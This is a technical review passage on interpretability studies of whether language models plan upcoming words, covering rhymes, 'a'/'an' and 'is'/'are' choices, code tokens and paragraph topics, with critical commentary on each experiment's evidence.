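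Jacopin raises this alternative and says he can't rule it out. He adds that different tasks involve different attention heads, which might mean that dedicated circuits maintain each choice. But heads can carry a choice to the output without making it resist correction, and the correction test doesn't distinguish these two roles.

Additivity doesn't guarantee that a leading word stays ahead either. In Gupta and colleagues' data, most words that led in early layers were overtaken because later layers added more in favour of other words. Whether a word keeps its lead depends on the size of that lead and on how much the remaining layers contribute against it, and both vary with the prompt.

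### Skipping layers and the sixteen-layer hypothesis

Jacopin's remaining evidence on depth comes from removing entire layers. He had Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers numbered 0 to 25, complete ten couplets under each of four conditions.

| Layers skipped | Couplets that rhymed |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 |
| 5–9 | 7 of 10 |
| 22–25 | 0 of 10 |
| 24–25 | 8 of 10 |

Jacopin reads the third row as evidence that layers 22 to 25 are necessary for commitment. But the intact model rhymed in only two of ten couplets, so a fall to zero is well within chance (p = 0.47 by Fisher's exact test). Comparing the last two rows is more informative. The model rhymed eight times with layers 24 and 25 skipped, and never with layers 22 and 23 skipped as well (p < 0.001). Layers 22 and 23 therefore matter for the rhyme, at least when the top two are missing. The rhyme may be chosen there, or those layers may just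 do processing that the final decoding step needs in order to read the state.

The last row also fits badly with irrevocable commitment. If the model rhymes more often without its top two layers (p = 0.02), then in the intact model those layers often replace a rhyme with something else. Jacopin calls their role "output refinement" and thinks that predicting the text format competes with the rhyme, but overriding a rhyme still reverses an earlier choice. Ten couplets per condition are too few to support a strong conclusion either way.

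Using the logit lens, Jacopin found that rhyme words appear at layer 14 in Gemma 2 2B and remain through the last layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, they appear in layers 11 to 14 but disappear by layer 15, the last layer. He proposes that a model can search for a rhyme within 16 layers but needs more than 16 to commit to one. He presents this as a hypothesis because the two models also differ in size, training data, tokenizer and attention design.

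As a general rule about commitment, the hypothesis conflicts with his own results on factual recall, where he describes the same 16-layer Llama model as committed by layer 12. The Zenodo record also reports a transition in GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers. The hypothesis could still hold for rhyme alone. But McLaughlin and colleagues showed that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B can find a rhyme for a single word with the help of a head in layer 12, so depth is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

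Jacopin suggests testing the idea on models that share their training but differ in depth, such as the Pythia family, but says the lack of cross-layer transcoders for Pythia is an obstacle. Activation patching doesn't need transcoders, and could be used to compare Pythia's 410-million-parameter model, which has 24 layers, with its one-billion-parameter model, which has 16. If depth matters more than size, the smaller model should retain a rhyme better than the larger one, provided that either can write rhymes.

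## Choosing "a" or "an": commitment a word or two ahead

Many wordings can lead up to the same rhyme, so it is hard to tell whether a model chose the earlier words to suit the rhyme. English articles give a cleaner test. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model can continue with "an accountant" or "a bookkeeper", and the right article depends on a word it has not yet written. If it writes "an" because "accountant" is coming, the later word has shaped the earlier one, which is the smallest possible case of backward planning. A model that didn't plan ahead would write "a", the more common form, and then choose a noun that fits.

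The choice of article depends on the next word, which may not be the noun, as in "a certified accountant". The model therefore has to predict only one word past the article.

*We Found an Neuron in GPT-2*, an early study, identified a single MLP neuron in GPT-2 Large that was crucial for predicting "an". The neuron's weights match the embedding of "an", which explains how the model can produce the article but not how it detects that a vowel sound is coming. Even GPT-2 Large predicted "an" too rarely, possibly because "a" is the safer guess.

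### From "financial records" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested the models on descriptions of 108 professions and 350 everyday objects. Claude 4 Sonnet generated the descriptions, and Hanna and Ameisen checked them by hand. They put one completed example before each description. Of the 458 answers, 105 take "an" and 353 take "a". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. Among the models whose circuits they traced, only Qwen3-14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

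For the accountant prompt, the circuit in Qwen3-14B runs as follows:

1. The description activates features for accounting at the last token of the prompt, "is".
2. These activate features that raise the score of "accountant" or of its first piece, "acc".
3. The accountant features activate further features that raise the score of "an".
4. The model writes "an", followed by "accountant".

The first three steps can all take place at one token position, in successive layers. The model computes the noun before the article, even though the noun comes later in the text. In the couplet experiments, by contrast, Ma and Rui followed the rhyme from one token to another.

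The accounting features appear to represent the word "accountant" or the topic of accounting wherever it comes up, not just when the model is planning. Because the prompt is about financial records, some of them might be active even if the model were not preparing to write "accountant". Their presence in the circuit is therefore a reason to test them, but not enough to show planning.

### Turning the planned word down and up

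To test the features on the whole dataset, Hanna and Ameisen identified them automatically. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either raised the score of the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most strongly activating texts. They then set these features to zero on prompts where the model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five on prompts where it had chosen the wrong one.

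Zeroing the planning features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying them made "an" much more likely where the model had missed it. Multiplying them also worked in the 4 and 8 billion parameter models, so these models seem to have the same mechanism but use it less reliably. When these two models missed a correct "an", they had far fewer planning features active than when they predicted it. As a control, Hanna and Ameisen altered the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing those occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them did not help.

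Neither intervention had much effect on prompts that call for "a", probably because "a" is the default. When an article is due, the model favours "a" whatever noun it has planned, so removing the noun changes little. For the model to write "an", the planned noun has to outweigh that preference. The circuits fit this explanation. On "an" prompts, a larger share of the total influence on the output passed through the planning features when the model was right than when it was wrong, while on "a" prompts the difference was smaller and in the other direction. A correct "a" is therefore almost no evidence that the model planned ahead.

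These interventions could also succeed if the output vector of an accountant feature happened to point partly towards "an", because boosting the feature would then raise the article's score directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by altering the planning features while holding all other features at their original values, which leaves only the direct route to the output. Zeroing the planning features then did much less damage, and multiplying them by five hurt performance about as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "an". The test doesn't show how general those later features are, and some could encode the articles of particular words, learned one by one.

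The model can also still change its planned noun after the article is written. Hanna and Ameisen supplied the article themselves and checked whether the model still produced the intended noun. Models above 4 billion parameters did so more than 80% of the time after the correct article, but even the best did so only 30% to 40% of the time after the wrong one. The planned noun usually determines the article, but a model given the wrong article often switches to a noun that fits it.

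### Verbs, Spanish nouns and Chinese measure words

The choice between "is" and "are" can also depend on a later word. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to compute the answer, 1, before it can write "is". Hanna and Ameisen generated 360 such problems from subtractions of small numbers. Here "are" is the default, and the results largely match those for the articles. The circuits contained features for the number 1 that activated features promoting "is". Zeroing them hurt performance and boosting them improved it, but only on problems that call for "is".

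Features for larger answers were rarer, either because the models have no special representation of those numbers or because the transcoders did not capture it. The "are" problems therefore had fewer planning features to alter, which makes the contrast between "is" and "are" less informative than the one between "a" and "an".

The smaller models failed even though they could do the arithmetic. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing text like "there are 1 dog". Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B were more sensitive to grammar and often changed the number to match the verb, answering 1 after "is" even when more than one animal remained.

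The Spanish test was much less successful. Its 411 descriptions each call for a noun with "el" or "la", such as "el pulpo" for a sea animal with eight tentacles. No model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases requiring it, and altering the planning features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen found few such features, and some of those responded to the English noun. A feature for "octopus" doesn't encode the gender of "pulpo", so the model would still have to find the Spanish noun before it could choose the article. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 may not be good enough at Spanish.

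Hanna and Ameisen also tested Chinese, which Qwen models handle well. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English has "a loaf of bread", and the noun determines which measure word is correct. In ten sentences, they suppressed the features for the coming noun and injected those from another sentence. In the most successful case, the measure word changed to the expected one 52% of the time. Freezing later features cut the effect by about half, so the direct route matters more here than it does for articles, possibly because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. Ten sentences are too few to say how general this is, but they show that the dependence isn't limited to the two English tasks.

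### A direction for words that take "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's circuits link particular nouns to "an" but don't show whether the model has a general rule. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for one in three small instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B). For each model, they collected about 9,000 tokens that follow "a" or "an" at least 30 times in Wikipedia and follow the same one at least 95% of the time. They trained a linear classifier to tell the "a" tokens from the "an" tokens using only their embeddings.

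A word's first letter usually predicts its article, so they trained the classifier only on words that follow this pattern, such as "banana" and "apple", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It got 41 of 41 exceptions right in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma. When they removed the single direction d that the classifier used and trained a new one on what remained, the new one did no better than chance, so all the usable information seems to lie along one line in the embedding space.

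To find out whether the models use this direction, Kim and Lee adapted a test from 1958 in which English speakers form the plurals of invented nouns such as "wug". They made up tokens with embeddings of the form

z(α) = z₀ + α·d

where z₀ is a random vector that resembles the embeddings of real words but has no component along d. Changing α moves the invented word from the "a" side to the "an" side and leaves everything else about it the same. They put the token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", which doesn't indicate the English article, and asked for a translation beginning "I saw".

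Of the 500 random vectors per model, nearly all led to "a" when α had the average value for words that take "a", and most led to "an" when it had the average for words that take "an". The altered token is in the Chinese sentence, several tokens before the article, so the change has to pass through the network to affect the article. The tendency was stronger for "a" than for "an", which fits the default in Hanna and Ameisen's results.

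Kim and Lee describe d as a sound direction, but their labels come from the articles that words take, not from pronunciation, so d might equally represent whether a word takes "an". One of their experiments favors the second reading. When they asked the models whether the invented noun begins with a vowel sound, moving the noun along d had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answer. The distinction matters little for the question of foresight, because either property belongs to a word that comes after the article.

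### Forecasting the next word

In the translation test, the noun is already in the prompt. In ordinary text the model has to predict it. Kim and Lee therefore looked at Wikipedia passages at the point where the model is about to write an article. They used FutureLens, a method from 2023 that trains a linear map

F(h) = W·h + b

from the hidden state at this point to the final hidden state one token later, after the article. Applying the model's decoding matrix to the result gives a forecast of the word after the article.

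In the late layers, the actual word was among the forecast's top five about 90% of the time, much more often than in a control that used randomly chosen tokens instead of articles. Kim and Lee kept a passage only if the model's first choice was right for both the article and the word after it. The 90% figure therefore applies only to easy cases and is weak evidence of how often a model predicts the next word in general. The control passages had to meet the same condition, so the selection biases the comparison less than it biases the 90% figure.

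They then tested whether the forecast affects the article. They used the map in reverse to carry d back to the earlier position:

s = Wᵀ·d / |Wᵀ·d|

When the model was about to write "a", they set the state's component along s to its average value for "an", and vice versa. At the best layers, this reversed 84% to 90% of the choices in the three small models. They repeated both experiments on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and on French and Italian models, where the articles "l'" and "uno" also depend on the sound of the next word.

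| Model | Next word in top five | Control | Articles reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (English) | 81.8% | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| Lucie-7B (French) | 94.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Minerva-7B (Italian) | 91.4% | 36.9% | 66.3% |

In the large Llama model, the 86.1% comes from layer 78 of 80. In all these models, steering worked only in the last layers, but the forecast became readable in earlier ones. This order suggests that the models first identify the likely next word and then choose the article.

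The steering result is weaker evidence for that account than its size suggests. If a state already favours "an", the next word will almost certainly begin with a vowel sound, so a map trained to forecast that word can rely on the preference for "an". The direction s may therefore partly be the direction that raises the score of "an" itself. Pushing along it just below the output would reverse the article even if the model had not forecast any noun. One could test this by removing from s whatever it shares with the difference between the output vectors for "an" and "a", then steering again. The objection applies less to the experiments of Hanna and Ameisen, who altered features for the noun and found that most of the effect passed through other features.

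### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

Hanna and Ameisen raise the objection that the model may have memorised "an accountant" as one multi-token expression. Writing "an" would then involve no more planning than writing the first token of a long word. They reply that the models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", which is much less likely to be stored as a unit.

Two of their other results also count against it. When they supplied the wrong article, models still sometimes wrote the intended noun, although "a accountant" is unlikely to be a stored expression. And when they boosted the planning features in the middle of simple children's stories, the models often produced the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. If the features stood for the whole expression, the models should have produced the article too. The second result also shows that a noun feature leads to an article only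 when the context requires one.

Kim and Lee's results with invented tokens are even harder to explain by memorisation. A model cannot have memorised an article for a word that did not exist during training, yet the article varied with the word's position along d. Models may still store some familiar phrases whole, and for these the difference between retrieving a phrase and planning a word is partly a matter of definition. But a model has to select even a stored phrase before writing its first word, so it would still be committed to "accountant", at least provisionally, when it writes "an".

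### Changing the answer at the end of a question

The accountant circuit operates at the token just before the article. Maar and colleagues intervened slightly earlier, at the end of a question. They chose ten pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and estimated steering vectors from 13 questions per noun. Claude Opus 4.1 generated these questions, and Maar and colleagues kept only those that at least two of three small models answered correctly. They then steered from one noun towards the other on new questions. Some of these suggested one of the nouns, while others, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", could be answered with either. At least three tokens separate the question mark from the answer: a line break, the word "Answer" and a colon.

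Steering made the target noun more frequent, and the article changed to match. Steering from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a" lowered the share of answers containing "an" and raised the share containing "a", and steering in the other direction did the reverse. This held in all 23 models. On the suggestive questions, though, steering produced the target noun much less often than questions about that noun did.

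The best place to steer was usually the last word of the question. The question mark was best only for the Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions and for one Qwen model on suggestive ones. A vector that separates questions about elephants from questions about whales also encodes the questions' descriptions of the animals, so adding it to the last word may in effect change the question. The model could then work out the new answer just before the article. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the noun and article change together, but weaker evidence that the model has chosen the noun by the end of the question.

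Maar and colleagues also ran a small verb test on Gemma3 27B, with questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" They steered the model at the question mark, between questions with the answer 1 and questions with the answer 3.

| Correct answer | Steered towards | Verb changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "are 3" | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| 3 | "is 1" | 9.4% | 9.0% |

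Under steering, the model wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time on the question about the keys. When Maar and colleagues supplied "is" without steering, the model never answered "1". They conclude that the vector changed a representation of the answer, not just the verb.

This conclusion is reasonable for that one question. But there were only ten test questions for each answer, and if the keys question was among them, it alone accounts for 9.3 of the 9.4 percentage points in the second row. In the first row, steering changed the verb in half the cases and the number in none, as if the vector mainly carried singular or plural. The test therefore shows that a planned number can affect the verb, but not that Gemma3 27B normally chooses the verb this way.

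The network components involved also differ from those for rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry rhyme information, in layers 30 and 31, contribute little to answering questions. A head in layer 39 seems to matter most there, and the final MLP layers then shape the prediction. The model thus seems to have separate routes for different kinds of upcoming content, which may take effect at different depths.

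### Planning and improvisation in code

Program code has many small dependencies of this kind, because a variable name or a comma often makes sense only given what follows. Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in short Python problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B solves correctly. They count a feature as evidence of planning only if its output vector ranks the planned token among its top candidates and suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes a token in between and removes the planned one. If a feature's output vector ranks a later token highly but the feature affects that token only at the position just before it, they call this improvisation.

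Testing every feature in every layer and at every token would take tens of millions of runs per prompt. They therefore narrow the search in stages:

1. Find the features that matter most for the next token, typically 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and token.
2. Keep those whose output vectors point at a token that the model writes later.
3. Group features that point at the same later token from the same place, about 50 to a group, and suppress each group as a whole.
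4. If the group passes the test, work backwards to find the earliest point at which suppression still removes the planned token.

Of 60 problems, the procedure labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left 36 unlabelled. Gemma 2 2B improvised in the one couplet the group tested, so the same small model can both plan and improvise. Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for which problems involve planning, and the label could change from one token to the next within a single solution.

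Their clearest example closely resembles "an accountant", because the first word of a line of code depends on an operation that comes two tokens later. Asked to form the largest number from a list of digits, the model begins its solution with `digits.sort()`. Just before it writes "digits", a feature for "sort" is already active in layer 17. Suppressing that feature makes the model start with `max_num` instead, never sort the list, and fail the tests.

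Another example shows that the criteria can go wrong. The task is to find the nth tetrahedral number, and the solution uses the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The procedure traces the plan for the "2" back to the lowest layer at the word "find" in "find the nth tetrahedral number". A transformer's state at "find" can't contain any information about the words after it, so the suppressed feature there could not have been a plan for this formula. The paper's appendix also gives the suppressed token as "1", not "2". If that is correct, the case should have counted as "can't say" under the group's own rules, because "1" already occurs in the prompt.

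The 13 cases are therefore better treated as possible examples of planning. Suppressing unrelated features just as strongly would show how often the procedure wrongly identifies planning.

Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 labelled problems to the base version of the model. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems (p = 0.02, Fisher's exact test). In some of the failures, it appeared to plan for the wrong token. On the tetrahedral problem, for example, it had features for a minus sign as well as for "2", and suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the correct formula. They infer that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan but doesn't create the ability to plan. However, the planning problems may simply be harder, which would also produce this gap in pass rates.

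## Ordinary prose: sentence ends, paragraph breaks and the distance of foresight

Grammar constrains the word after "an", and rhyme constrains the last word of a couplet. Most prose has no such constraint on a word many tokens ahead, so committing to one early is less useful to a model. The model may still commit to something less specific, such as the subject of the next paragraph, and the tokens that end sentences and paragraphs are natural places to look for that.

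### Exact words fade within eight tokens

Ma and Rui used general text as a control for their couplets. They had their three main models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, using greedy decoding. At each layer they trained linear probes to predict the token k places ahead, and counted a prediction as correct if that token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and by k = 8 no layer's probe did better than guessing from word frequencies.

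With about 21,000 test tokens, this result is not due to chance, but the task was hard. If the training passages were as long as the test passages, the probes learned from roughly 105,000 examples, fewer than the number of tokens in any of the three vocabularies, so they had little opportunity to learn to recognize an upcoming rare word. The result is therefore evidence against the models encoding the wording eight tokens ahead in an easily readable form, but a model could still represent what a sentence will be about without having fixed its words.

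*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported more promising results. It tested how well a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, predicts the tokens beyond the next one. Two of its four methods were linear maps. One mapped the state to scores over the vocabulary, and the other, which Kim and Lee adopted for articles, mapped it to the final hidden state at a later token. The remaining two methods put the state into an unrelated prompt, either a fixed phrase such as "Could you please tell me more about" or ten vectors trained for the purpose, and let the model continue. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer, counting tokens from the one that holds the state.

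| Method | Second token ahead | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to a later state | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| State in a fixed prompt | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| State in a learned prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

A bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it, gets 20.1% for the second token.

Surprisingly, accuracy barely falls with distance in the last row and rises in the row above, probably because Pal and colleagues added the tokens the model had written before asking for the next one. To predict the fourth token, the model could read the first three, which help regardless of what the transplanted state contains. The linear maps had only the state, and their accuracy fell by almost half within two tokens, which agrees well with Ma and Rui.

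The test also favoured predictable text, because it used only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token. Accuracy for the second token still ranged from 26% when the model's confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. The tokens that can be read early seem to be mostly the rest of a stretch that was nearly certain anyway. The second token was most readable in the middle layers, around layer 14, whereas the next token was most readable at the top.

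Hanna and Ameisen provide causal evidence in prose from a small experiment. While Qwen3 models continued 100 simple children's stories, they activated features that had promoted a rhyme word some tokens before it was due. The models often then wrote the word, and the larger ones sometimes led up to it with a suitable phrase, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". But the effect was sensitive to the strength of the steering, and few outputs managed to contain the word, remain coherent and adapt the context to it all at once. A model can evidently prepare for a word over a short phrase of prose, but the experimenters supplied the word in this case.

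### A horizon measured from compressed states

To avoid the weaknesses of probes, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much the states for the text so far have in common with the states that decide later tokens. They trained their own models, mostly of the size of GPT-3 Small, and proceeded as follows:

1. They collected the hidden states at every token of the prefix, in all layers except the last.
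2. An encoder network turned each collection into one vector r and replaced it with the nearest of K stored vectors. The number of that stored vector is the code for the prefix.
3. A decoder network had to rebuild the original states from the stored vector, which pushed the codes to preserve the main differences between prefixes.
4. A separate encoder did the same for the final-layer state that decides each later token.
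5. They counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed the mutual information.

For a prefix code A and a later code B, the mutual information is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log[ p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. Suppose there are only two codes on each side, both equally common. If they always match, knowing one removes all doubt about the other and the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 80% of the time it is 0.28 bits, and if they are unrelated it is 0. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided each value by the largest one in the same experiment, so only the shape of the curve over later tokens is meaningful.

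That shape depended on the task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the prefix shared most information with the state that determines the next token, and ten tokens later the value had fallen to about a fifth. In a second task, the prompt listed the connections of a graph and the model had to write a path from a start node to a goal. On paths of four nodes, the prefix shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, which seems reasonable because the second intermediate node has to be a neighbour of the goal. On paths of six nodes, the information stayed fairly high for all the intermediate nodes.

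The absolute length of such a horizon means little. Under greedy decoding, a prefix fully determines every later token, so a lossless code would predict the tenth state as well as the first. The decay therefore partly reflects information the codes discard. Comparing horizons across tasks is safer, though each task has its own model and codes.

They also used the path-finding task to look for answers that the model could have given but didn't. Each problem had two correct paths and an incorrect one, the decoy, that shared no nodes with them. On the problems that the model solved, they measured how much information the prefix shared with the unused correct path and divided it by how much it shared with the decoy. The ratio was 7.60 for short paths, where the model was right 92% of the time, and 1.45 for long ones, where it was right 60% of the time. For models trained to predict several tokens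 at once, the ratios were 6.29 and 1.82.

So the states before the answer contain traces of a correct path that the model never writes. The model could still have chosen the other path by the last token of the prompt, because a code summarises all the prefix tokens together and the unwritten path could remain readable at earlier tokens. Changing the states and observing which path the model writes would help to show whether it had already chosen or was still undecided when it began to write.

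For natural language, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mainly measured where information about upcoming tokens sits. They trained an eight-layer model on web text and divided the prefix into blocks of 16 tokens. The most recent block and the last layers shared the most information with the state that decides the next token, though earlier blocks also shared some. Most of the recent block's contribution came from its final token. These results are compatible with a short horizon in prose, but the team plotted the curve that would show such a horizon only for the artificial grammar.

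### Transplanting a paragraph break

At longer distances, the subject of upcoming text may be a better thing to look for than its exact tokens. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) looked at the subject of a whole paragraph. They asked Gemma 2 9B to write about one topic and then another, and collected 1,000 texts from 20 pairs of topics. From each text they took the model's states at the double newline between the two paragraphs. They inserted these states at every layer into a prompt containing only a start marker and a double newline, then let the model write.

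They then used a model to turn each text into a vector and measured the cosine distance between the results and the original second paragraph, where 0 means that two vectors point the same way. The average distance was 0.97 for the empty prompt and 0.21 with the transplanted states. For a fairer comparison, they gave the empty prompt the first words of the original paragraph. One token reduced the distance to 0.62, and two reduced it to 0.30.

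A transplanted break was therefore slightly more informative than the paragraph's first two tokens. In this set-up, those tokens could reveal much of the topic, since paragraphs often opened with phrases like "Renewable energy sources are". In informal trials with more specific topics, only part of the topic transferred. "Alternative energy storage" became alternative energy sources, and recent findings in astrophysics became artificial intelligence.

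The double newline may matter because tokens near the change of topic gave nearly all their attention to their own paragraph, so information about the topic would have to pass through the break. But that attention measurement is an average over all heads. A few specialised heads could still retrieve the topic from the prompt, as five heads do for the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, without noticeably changing the average.

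Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, repeated the transplant on more varied text from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They also trained a linear map from the states at the break to the vector that a text autoencoder would assign to the next paragraph. The autoencoder's decoder then turned that vector into text. A language model graded how well each result matched the original. Similarity in the table is cosine similarity, so higher values mean a closer match.

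| Source of the new paragraph | Average similarity | Related subject or closer | At least moderate shared detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Transplanted break | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map from the break | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Empty prompt and first 5 tokens | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Empty prompt and first 10 tokens | – | 51% | – |
| All the text so far | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

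By average similarity, a paragraph break provides about as much information about the coming paragraph as five of that paragraph's tokens would. This information is mostly about the general subject. After a text on migraines, for example, the linear map produced a paragraph about managing migraine symptoms, while the transplant produced one about sleep.

The empty prompt is a weak baseline for such a claim. The original instructions named a title and the topics to cover, so a state that recorded only the article's subject would easily beat it. A better baseline would be a paragraph from elsewhere in the same article. If the text decoded from the paragraph break matched the next paragraph no better than it matched that one, there would be no sign of a plan for the next paragraph.

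The last row of the table bears more directly on commitment. There, the model wrote the paragraph again from the same point, with the same context and a little randomness in the sampling. The second attempt nearly always kept to a related subject, but in about a fifth of cases the two versions did not share even moderate detail. The subject was settled by the time the model reached the break, but some of the content was still open. The share with open content may be smaller than a fifth, because the grading scale gave a separate low score to pairs with no details to compare, such as headings. A higher sampling temperature would probably leave more open.

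### The next topic appears at the break

If the model turns to the next paragraph at the break, transplanting states from the tokens just before it should reveal little about that paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B with 20 pairs of topics, using states from up to ten tokens on either side of the break. The average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 for tokens before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. In one text that moved from blockchain to ancient Mayan architecture, architecture became prominent only at the double newline.

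They interpret this as planning just in time. The prompt had specified both topics, so the model had the second one available throughout the first paragraph. At the break, that topic entered the state in a form that made the model write about it. The method can't detect much else, because a state from the middle of a sentence about blockchain makes the model continue that sentence, and a faint record of the next topic would not show in the output. A probe for the second topic at those earlier tokens could find such a record.

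A further experiment tested whether the double newline itself triggers the change. Pochinkov and colleagues replaced tokens near the real break with a double newline and repeated the transplant from there. When the newline came five tokens too early, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, well above the 0.12 for ordinary tokens before the break. When it came five tokens too late, the similarity was 0.31. At the original position it was 0.62. The same position had scored 0.48 in the first experiment, so small differences between the two experiments mean little.

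A paragraph break can therefore cause the model to retrieve the next topic before the first paragraph is complete. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the token can sometimes cause a plan to form but doesn't do so in general. Their caution is sensible because the effect varied so much from token to token.

They also tested which layers affect the next topic, using a model with 42 layers, the same number as Gemma 2 9B. The model wrote about cleaning a house and then about either kidney disease or monster trucks. At the paragraph break, they combined the lower-layer states from one text with the upper-layer states from the other, and varied the layer where the switch happened. Layers up to 25 had almost no effect on the topic, and layers 25 to 35 had the most. The last layer had a separate effect, which they attribute to its direct influence on the first word.

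The experimenters set the state at every layer, so the result shows where later tokens read the topic from. The model may have computed the topic in earlier layers. The range is about 60% to 80% of the model's depth.

### Predicting a whole response from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for plans that cover the entire response. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, they trained probes to predict a property of the full answer, such as its length, from the hidden states of the prompt that produce the answer's first token. They define a model as planning its response if such a probe gives non-trivial predictions.

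Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map to predict an outline of the whole text from nearly the same position, the newline after the prompt. About 54% of the decoded outlines had a subject at least moderately related to that of the real outline, but only 24% shared even minimal detail with it. For an article about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, the decoded outline began with the "discovery of small-scale dinosaurs". The instructions had again named the topics, so the decoded subjects could have come from them.

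Hanna and Ameisen object to calling such results planning. They repeated the approach with the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked each model to add one sentence that introduces a new animal. They kept the stories in which the new animal was one of the four most common, usually 600 or more stories, and trained a small neural network to predict the animal from the state at the last token of the prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first, similar to Dong and colleagues' result. Two Qwen3 models came close to 0.6 and the others stayed below 0.5. Random guessing among four animals would give about 0.25 at most.

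They then tested whether the model uses the information the probe reads. They paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced the last token's state in one prompt with that from the other, at all layers at once. If the model had already selected an animal at that token, the new sentence should contain the other prompt's animal. Hanna and Ameisen present the experiment as evidence that successful probing does not establish planning. But the rest of the original prompt stays in place, so a failed swap would show only that the last token's state doesn't determine the animal by itself.

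A probe can predict a frog from a state that records a pond, even if the model chooses the animal only when it reaches the noun, just as it can predict "night" from a state that records only "fright". Dong and colleagues' example of length may have the same explanation, because a request for a list of ten items implies a longer answer than a yes-or-no question does.

### What a full stop holds

A boundary token may summarise the text before it or prepare the text after it. Only preparation involves a commitment to upcoming content, but a good summary also helps a probe predict what comes next.

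*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* gives an idea of how much a summary can contain. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in that paper, replaced the encodings that language models form of their inputs with vectors from a simple equation. The equation pairs each word's vector f with a vector r for its role, such as subject or object, and adds up the pairs:

E = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

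The symbol ⊗ stands for multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b adjust the result to the model's format. The models' behaviour remained largely the same. Editing a role also had the expected effect. After the input "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject to the object made the model behave as if the input had described a clever lawyer.

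An encoding like this causally affects the model's output, but it describes a sentence already in the text. If a full stop held such an encoding, swapping the model's state at that full stop could change the next sentence even if the model had planned nothing there. An intervention at a boundary is therefore evidence of planning only if the two source texts differ in what comes next and match as closely as possible in what came before. Ma and Rui's pairs of couplets do not fully meet this condition, because the rhyme word is part of the first line.

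He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, tracked a language model's hidden states across the tokens of English stories. At the ends of sentences, the path of the states became straighter (successive changes pointed in more similar directions), and the states varied locally in more dimensions. After the boundary, the states changed by larger amounts. Whether a word ended a sentence helped explain this geometry beyond what the measured processing demands explained, but it explained much less about how predictable the next token was.

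This order fits a model that finishes one sentence at its end and takes up new content mostly as the next one begins. But He and colleagues measured the size and direction of changes, not their content, so a large change after a full stop could come from information in the first word of the new sentence.

The paragraph experiments separate the two roles a little better. Pochinkov and colleagues used Gemma 2 for their position test because Llama 3 merges a full stop and a following double newline into one token, while Gemma 2 keeps them separate. The second topic first became prominent at the double newline. In the blockchain example, the transplanted text at that token had a similarity of 0.50 to 0.60 with the second topic, but still 0.20 to 0.30 with the first. The break seems to carry some of the old paragraph's content as well as the subject of the new one.

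In *Future Lens*, states at punctuation marks were not unusually predictive of upcoming tokens. With the learned prompt at layer 14, they predicted the second token ahead 47.8% of the time, compared with 46.9% for short tokens of any kind and 52.1% for long ones. The punctuation marks included hyphens and fragments of code as well as full stops, so the 47.8% figure could hide a difference specific to sentence ends.

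## Answers and decisions in written reasoning

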